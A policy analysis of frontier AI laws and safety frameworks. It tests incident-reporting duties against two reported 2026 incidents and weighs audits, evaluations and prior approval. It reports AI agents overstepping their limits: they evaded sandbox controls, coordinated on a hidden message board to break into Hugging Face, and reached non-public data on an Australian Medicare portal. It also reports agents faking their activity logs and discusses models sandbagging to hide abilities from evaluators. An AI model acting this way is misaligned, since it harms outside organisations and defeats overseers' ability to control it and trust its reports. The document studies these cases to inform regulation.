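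All five proposals assumed that safety frameworks or standards were necessary and that developers, users and officials must share information. They agreed much less about which techniques reduce risk. Only SB 1047 assumed that a developer could shut a model down completely. The cases are old because CSET drafted the report before SB 53. Narayanan and colleagues also warn that one proposal cannot represent a whole sector. Still, agreement among such different groups is better evidence of common ground than agreement among bills that copied one another.

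CSET also found that four of the five proposals relied on outside auditors with the capacity and access to examine frontier models. Narayanan and colleagues doubted that there were enough such auditors, and cited research that found that some auditors were not independent and some audit standards had a poorly defined scope.

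## Incident reporting compared through two incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of an Australian government agency and of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, the EU's code of practice, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act each include a duty to report incidents. If all six duties had been in force and had covered the models involved, some would have required a report within days, while others would probably have required none.

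### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it revealed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company had detected the intrusion and shut it down without help.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had been taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards and had evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a hidden message board, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of broad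 access to Hugging Face's customer data.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the second incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then got into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* cites the deputy prime minister as saying that the portal holds aggregated statistics rather than patients' records.

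OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The government disclosed the breach on 24 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

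### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it results in "death or bodily injury" (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law puts the same condition on stolen model weights, and neither of the two incidents met it.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident fell below the law's threshold. He said companies had disclosed the summer's incidents voluntarily, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His appears to be the only official interpretation published for any of the six duties. The answers for the other five duties, and for the Medicare breach, are inferences from each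 text's wording.

At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, described a higher threshold for reporting than the law sets. She said a loss of control would have to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injured one person would be reportable.

SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers might have covered the Hugging Face attack, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local reports. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's statement that the law excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad.

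The harder condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company could be evidence of that, but OpenAI could answer that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its findings, so the state might have reason to look at the clause again. The clause does not fit the Medicare breach, in which the agent is known only to have bypassed an Australian agency's restrictions.

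New York's amended act uses California's list, and Illinois's law follows the same template, so both would probably lead to the same results as California's law. Two earlier bills were broader. New York's original bill covered some cases of a model acting on its own initiative, and Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

The FRONTIER Act drops the condition of death or injury for both stolen weights and loss of control. The House text lists "Loss of control of such model" as an incident but does not define the phrase. It could mean that a model did something serious that its developer had neither authorised nor noticed, and both events would then count. It could also mean that the developer could no longer stop the model. OpenAI could then argue that it never lost control, because it halted the tests once it understood what had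 happened. The first reading is more sensible, because a company cannot stop an attack it does not know about, but Congress could remove the doubt with a one-sentence definition.

The EU's code covers a "serious cybersecurity breach" involving a model. An attack on a company's live systems very probably qualifies, if the AI Act applies to models in testing. The Medicare breach is a less clear case. The agent made a government server carry out its instructions, but OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal information, and the code leaves "serious" to judgement. The breach also happened outside the EU.

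The AI Incident Reporting Act fits best because it covers a model that behaves as if it is trying to gain unauthorised access to other systems. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the attack, and it might have invoked the bill's exception for behaviour provoked by a test. But the test was not designed to provoke an attack on an outside company, and one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already in use, which would rule out the exception for that model. The exception is even harder to apply to the Medicare agent, which was researching medical spending.

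### When the reports would have been due

The reporting deadlines start at different moments. In California, the deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. Under the EU's code, it runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In New York and under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it runs from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, it runs from when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief".

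The table counts from 20 July for the Hugging Face incident and from 12 August for the Medicare breach. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by that date at the latest.

| Deadline | Duty | Who receives the report | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, New York, Illinois and FRONTIER Act, if lives are in imminent danger | Police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority | Not required | Not required |
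| 72 hours | New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required, or 23 July under the deception clause | Not required |
| 72 hours | Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Probably the same as New York | Probably not required |
| 72 hours | FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | 23 July, on the broad reading of "loss of control" | 15 August, on the same reading |
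| 5 days | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 25 July | 17 August, if the breach was serious |
| 7 days | AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | 27 July | 19 August |
| 15 days | California | Office of Emergency Services | Not required, according to the state; 4 August if the deception clause applied | Not required |

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within about a day, sooner than any of these reporting deadlines required. But it emailed Australia about the Medicare breach four weeks after documenting it. Even California's 15-day deadline would have passed two weeks earlier, on 27 August, if the state's definition had covered the breach.

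The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period might also have started earlier, because it depends on the facts a developer has learned, even if the developer has not drawn the right conclusion from them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If those signs were enough for a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lost control of a model, the 72 hours would have run out before the attack began.

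None of the six duties appears to require the developer to tell the victim. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report on the Medicare breach would have gone to an official in Washington, who would have had to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". Australia might not have learned of the breach any sooner. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face did not learn of the attack on it from OpenAI, and that OpenAI discovered its own role only when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

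### What the duties would have missed

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The state laws and the EU's code would probably not have required OpenAI to report either, since no serious harm had followed. The FRONTIER Act would have required reports only on the broad reading of "loss of control".

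Even the AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers near misses, would not have led to a prompt report of the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had overlooked it. The company documented the breach almost two months after it occurred, and might not have found it without the retrospective review.

In August OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to address this. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Requiring this monitoring would make a reporting requirement more useful. The proposed wording would probably have covered both incidents, but not an escape that threatened no one outside the company.

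One company's disclosure can help another find its own incidents. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the Hugging Face incident had prompted the company to review 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so a reporting duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP might not have covered what it did.

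An incident report may also contain little about why the company failed. The FRONTIER Act requires reports to include the date, the reason the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use, although the Under Secretary could ask for more. The EU's code eventually requires a root cause analysis. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, but limited the period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it began on 26 June. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident.

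### The case against wider definitions

California's Office of Emergency Services defends a limited duty to report, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one, and the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report a developer sends. The number of reports depends on which incidents the duty covers. Anthropic's three cases amount to about one for every 47,000 logs, which suggests that intrusions into other organisations' systems are rare enough for an office to handle. Requiring reports of every attempt to get around a restriction could produce far more.

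California may be receiving too few incident reports for now. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, he replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not mention any reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, treats how to sort incident information as one of the state's main design choices. It also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

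A wider definition would also expose developers to more legal risk. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and a report to the state could become evidence in a case like that. A company's lawyers might then want staff to write down less or search less thoroughly for unnoticed incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this by keeping reports out of most legal proceedings, but this also limits what officials can do with them.

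Incident reports can also leak. California exempts them from public-records requests, but the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Each extra copy gives hackers another chance to learn about a weakness. Services Australia did not confirm the flaw in its portal until 15 September, so a detailed report in August would have described an unrepaired flaw that gave access to a government server. This risk is a good reason to restrict who can read such reports, and an even better reason to require developers to warn the victim before they file one.

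## Arguments and evidence about what is sufficient

A minimum set of controls is sufficient if it keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Nobody can yet measure this directly, because the laws are new and the disasters they aim to prevent have not happened. The available evidence covers how companies have treated their own safety frameworks, how well tests work, and what happened in other industries that relied on auditors or required approval.

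### Is a standard written by the developer enough?

The main argument for letting developers write the standard is that the technology changes quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework in September 2023, its models were essentially chatbots. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A statute that fixed the tests in 2023 would probably have covered little of what such agents can do. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains the case for starting with disclosure, as SB 53 does, but asks whether companies' reports will contain useful information or become boilerplate.

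The argument against letting companies set their own standards is that they can lower them just when meeting them becomes expensive. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. Developers also choose which risks their frameworks address. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophic ones.

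Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first framework of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. It consisted of conditional promises. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before continuing, and it would pause if it could not provide them. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe what changed:

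| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too high | An implied promise to pause training and release | No such promise |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | A commitment at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must pursue its published safety goals once a model can fit two years of past AI progress into one |
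| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Safeguards already in place | Required | Still required |

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that if it paused alone, less careful developers could overtake it and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Some of the promised safeguards may also have been impossible to implement. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

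These are reasonable arguments for changing the policy, but they weaken the case for relying on such policies. A promise that depends on what competitors do gives the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise is less clear. The policy had always contained an escape clause, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy but was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

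Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic has largely replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that it judges reasonable itself. Williams and Freund were negative at first but came to prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new risk reports, though these still rely mostly on what Anthropic says about itself. But even people who followed the policy closely had misunderstood how binding it was, and Anthropic could change it without any outsider's agreement.

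SB 53 might not have prevented the change. The law lets a company revise its framework, and Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic weakens its better-known policy but still follows that framework, California may have no grounds to object.

In the same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

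OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

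Even if OpenAI's reading is right, OpenAI explained it in the safety report it published with the model, so nobody could challenge it before release. A regulator that had approved the framework could have settled its meaning earlier. But the dispute supports the case for disclosure, since the Midas Project could not have made its complaint if the framework had been secret.

Outside graders have given the frameworks low marks. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in December 2025 and announced the results in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Few of the grades were above a C, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). In the institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F. No company scored above D+ on "existential safety", which concerns preparations for severe failures of AI.

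eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the overall scores measure how companies govern themselves, not how safely a particular model performs. The institute is also a campaigning organisation, but Stelling and colleagues arrived at similarly low scores by a different method.

Company standards have some effect. Anthropic says that it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because of its policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. So a developer's own standard can lead to safeguards that the company can maintain without its competitors' cooperation. The record gives little reason to expect a company to keep promises that would make it fall behind its competitors. It also does not show that a government would write better standards, because no government standard for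 catastrophic risk has been enforceable long enough to compare.

### Can evaluations carry the weight placed on them?

Under the EU's code and several US proposals, what happens to a model depends on its test results. Tests can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, and without them officials would have to treat all large models alike. But such rules work only if the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

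Anthropic found it harder than it had expected to tell whether its models had passed the thresholds in its policy. Some clearly approached them, but the company says the science of evaluation is not developed enough to give "dispositive answers" about whether they passed. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high, though, because answering questions about biology is not the same as making a weapon.

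A better test would measure whether the model helps people do real laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, explain why outside evaluators may miss dangerous behaviour:

- They rarely have more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days.
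- They have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developer.
- Most can only send the model questions and read its answers, without seeing how it works inside.
- The model may have seen the test questions during training, and companies often refuse to promise that they will not train on an evaluator's material.
- The conditions of a test may differ from those of real use.

The worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000. An evaluator who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. If the public holds ten million conversations with the model, it will give dangerous help about 1,000 times.

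This example assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability (sandbagging). Running more tests of the same kind would not fix this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors look for sandbagging by examining a model's internal workings, but evaluators rarely get that access. The EU's code requires testers to guard against the problem, though they may not be able to.

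Tests are better at showing that a model needs more safeguards than at showing that it is safe without them. If a model writes a working attack on a computer network during a test, it is clearly capable of doing so, but if it fails, the reason may be that the evaluator prompted it poorly or ran out of time.

Because many results will be uncertain, a rule also has to specify how to handle uncertainty. OpenAI handled two uncertain results differently for GPT-5.3-Codex. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the document OpenAI published with the model, says that the company lacked definitive evidence of high cyber capability but treated the model as having it. On autonomy, OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive test and relied on substitute tests, which the model did not pass, and its own experts' opinion. It concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker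 OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If the framework had required the same caution about autonomy, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards or find better evidence. The EU's code takes a similar approach by requiring a safety margin for errors in tests. Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead require the government to prove an imminent danger, so an ambiguous result would usually leave the model available.

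### Can outside auditors be independent and competent?

Much of the evidence about safety is confidential, and the public could not interpret all of it, but an auditor can read it on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies' claims and to judge their systems and practices against outside standards. The 48 authors include Bengio and Ball. Several work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, so they would gain from more auditing but also know a good deal about its faults.

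The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the risk. For instance, the public version of a model might have strong safeguards while staff use a more powerful version with few of them. A later change to the software around a model can also make an accurate finding out of date within days.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor relies mostly on what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor could detect deliberate deception.

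| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Mainly one system, tested from outside, and some internal documents | A gap between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, some of their inner workings, internal records and staff | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
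| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Perhaps late 2027 |

The two later dates depended on large investments soon after January 2026. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Both levels have modest costs. A $1 million audit would cost a company just past California's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

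Finding qualified people is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating frontier AI safety. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests for deception, has about 15 to 20. Most of these organisations test models for particular dangers, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. They think the field could provide broad coverage at the lower levels by drawing on accountants, lawyers and computer security firms, but could not immediately meet demand at the highest level.

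Auditors would also find it hard to stay independent because there are so few frontier developers. In other industries, a common warning sign is an auditor that earns more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees from one client. If an auditor's only income were equal fees from frontier developers, it would need ten clients to stay within a 10 percent limit and seven to stay within a 15 percent limit. The United States has only about five frontier laboratories, so the auditor would need other work or a different source of money. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher for AI.

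Evaluators also depend on developers for access. A company that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model, which could stop an evaluator's work even if the evaluator took no fee. A law requiring access would remove part of this pressure, but the company could still hire a different evaluator the following year.

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting. It was checking accounts it had helped to shape, and losing the client would have cost it both fees. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect auditors. The new rules reduced some conflicts of interest, but the board's inspections have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking. Companies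 still pay their auditors, who continue to have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud.

The comparison is also encouraging, because accountants routinely examine secret information about competing companies and investors rely on what they report. The Enron case is therefore a better argument for public inspection of auditors and strict rules against selling consulting to companies they audit than for abandoning audits. AI auditors would also have to work without agreed standards comparable to accounting rules.

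Brundage and colleagues want to move away from having companies pay their own auditors. Insurers could pay instead, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could distribute money from an industry levy, much as in ARI's plan. Brundage and colleagues admit there is little evidence about how well these alternatives work and do not choose between them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private firms do most of the audits while the government accredits the firms and punishes negligence. Government examiners would not depend on developers' fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They also think that using private auditors would keep any one institution from holding too much power over AI.

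For now, a competent auditor can catch careless work and broken promises, which makes an audit like Illinois's worth having and a real improvement over self-assessment. But when the paper appeared, no available audit could rule out deliberate deception, so a law could not depend on auditors to catch a dishonest company.

### Must someone be able to stop a model?

Disclosure, testing and audits can show that a model is dangerous without preventing its release. Under prior approval, a developer may not release a model until an authority is satisfied that it is safe enough. The United States began requiring approval of medicines only after an untested drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937, according to Brundage and colleagues. Supporters of prior approval for AI do not want to wait for an AI disaster, which could be far larger.

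Prior approval would also address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because it would bind rival developers too. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for stronger regulation. The company has since proposed federal rules, but its leaked draft bill would make it hard to stop a model. Developers would still worry about foreign competitors under a national rule.

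Critics of prior approval fear that officials would abuse it, and emergency orders face the same objection. ARI calls the administration's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models a "de facto" licensing scheme, and argues that the consequences of breaking safety rules should not depend on political whims.

This episode supports both sides. It shows that the fear of arbitrary power is realistic, but that the lack of a licensing law did not protect the companies. Written grounds and a right of appeal would help, but they could not guarantee that officials would apply the grounds honestly.

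Requiring approval also delays the benefits of new models. If every new model waits 60 days for approval, and a leading model normally stays ahead for 180 days, the wait takes up a third of that time. Customers can still use the previous model, so they lose only some of the benefit, but their technology is always two months older than it could have been. If a model can find software flaws, the wait might also leave those flaws open to attackers for longer.

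Approval could also harm competition. Narayanan and colleagues say that a balanced licensing system must protect national security without making a licence too hard for less established companies to get. Large developers can afford to leave a model unused during a long application, while a new company might run out of money. A threshold based on compute or spending would exempt most small companies, but a young laboratory with an advanced model would still face the problem.

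Approval is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, a cautious official might refuse every advanced model, while one under pressure might approve them all. The second danger has a precedent in aviation, where US regulators let Boeing do much of the work of certifying its own aircraft and approved the 737 MAX before its fatal crashes. Brundage and colleagues conclude that regulators without their own technical expertise can end up granting approval without real scrutiny. Narayanan and colleagues found that four of the five proposals they examined assume that government has enough technical talent, and warn that it may not.

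A power to stop a model after release is less burdensome than requiring approval beforehand, because developers would never have to wait for permission to release most models. It works reasonably well when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, but not once the weights are public. The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger for publishing a dangerous model's weights than for offering a service that the developer can suspend.

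The evidence supports giving some authority outside the company the power to stop a model. Anthropic has said it cannot hold back alone, and an audit or published report does not oblige a company to act. The evidence does not show that every frontier model should need permission first. China's checks before release are weak evidence either way, because they mostly concern forbidden content.

Approval at release would also come too late to prevent some harms, such as the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests. To stop such an attack, an authority would need power over training and internal use, and would have to learn of the danger during the tests.
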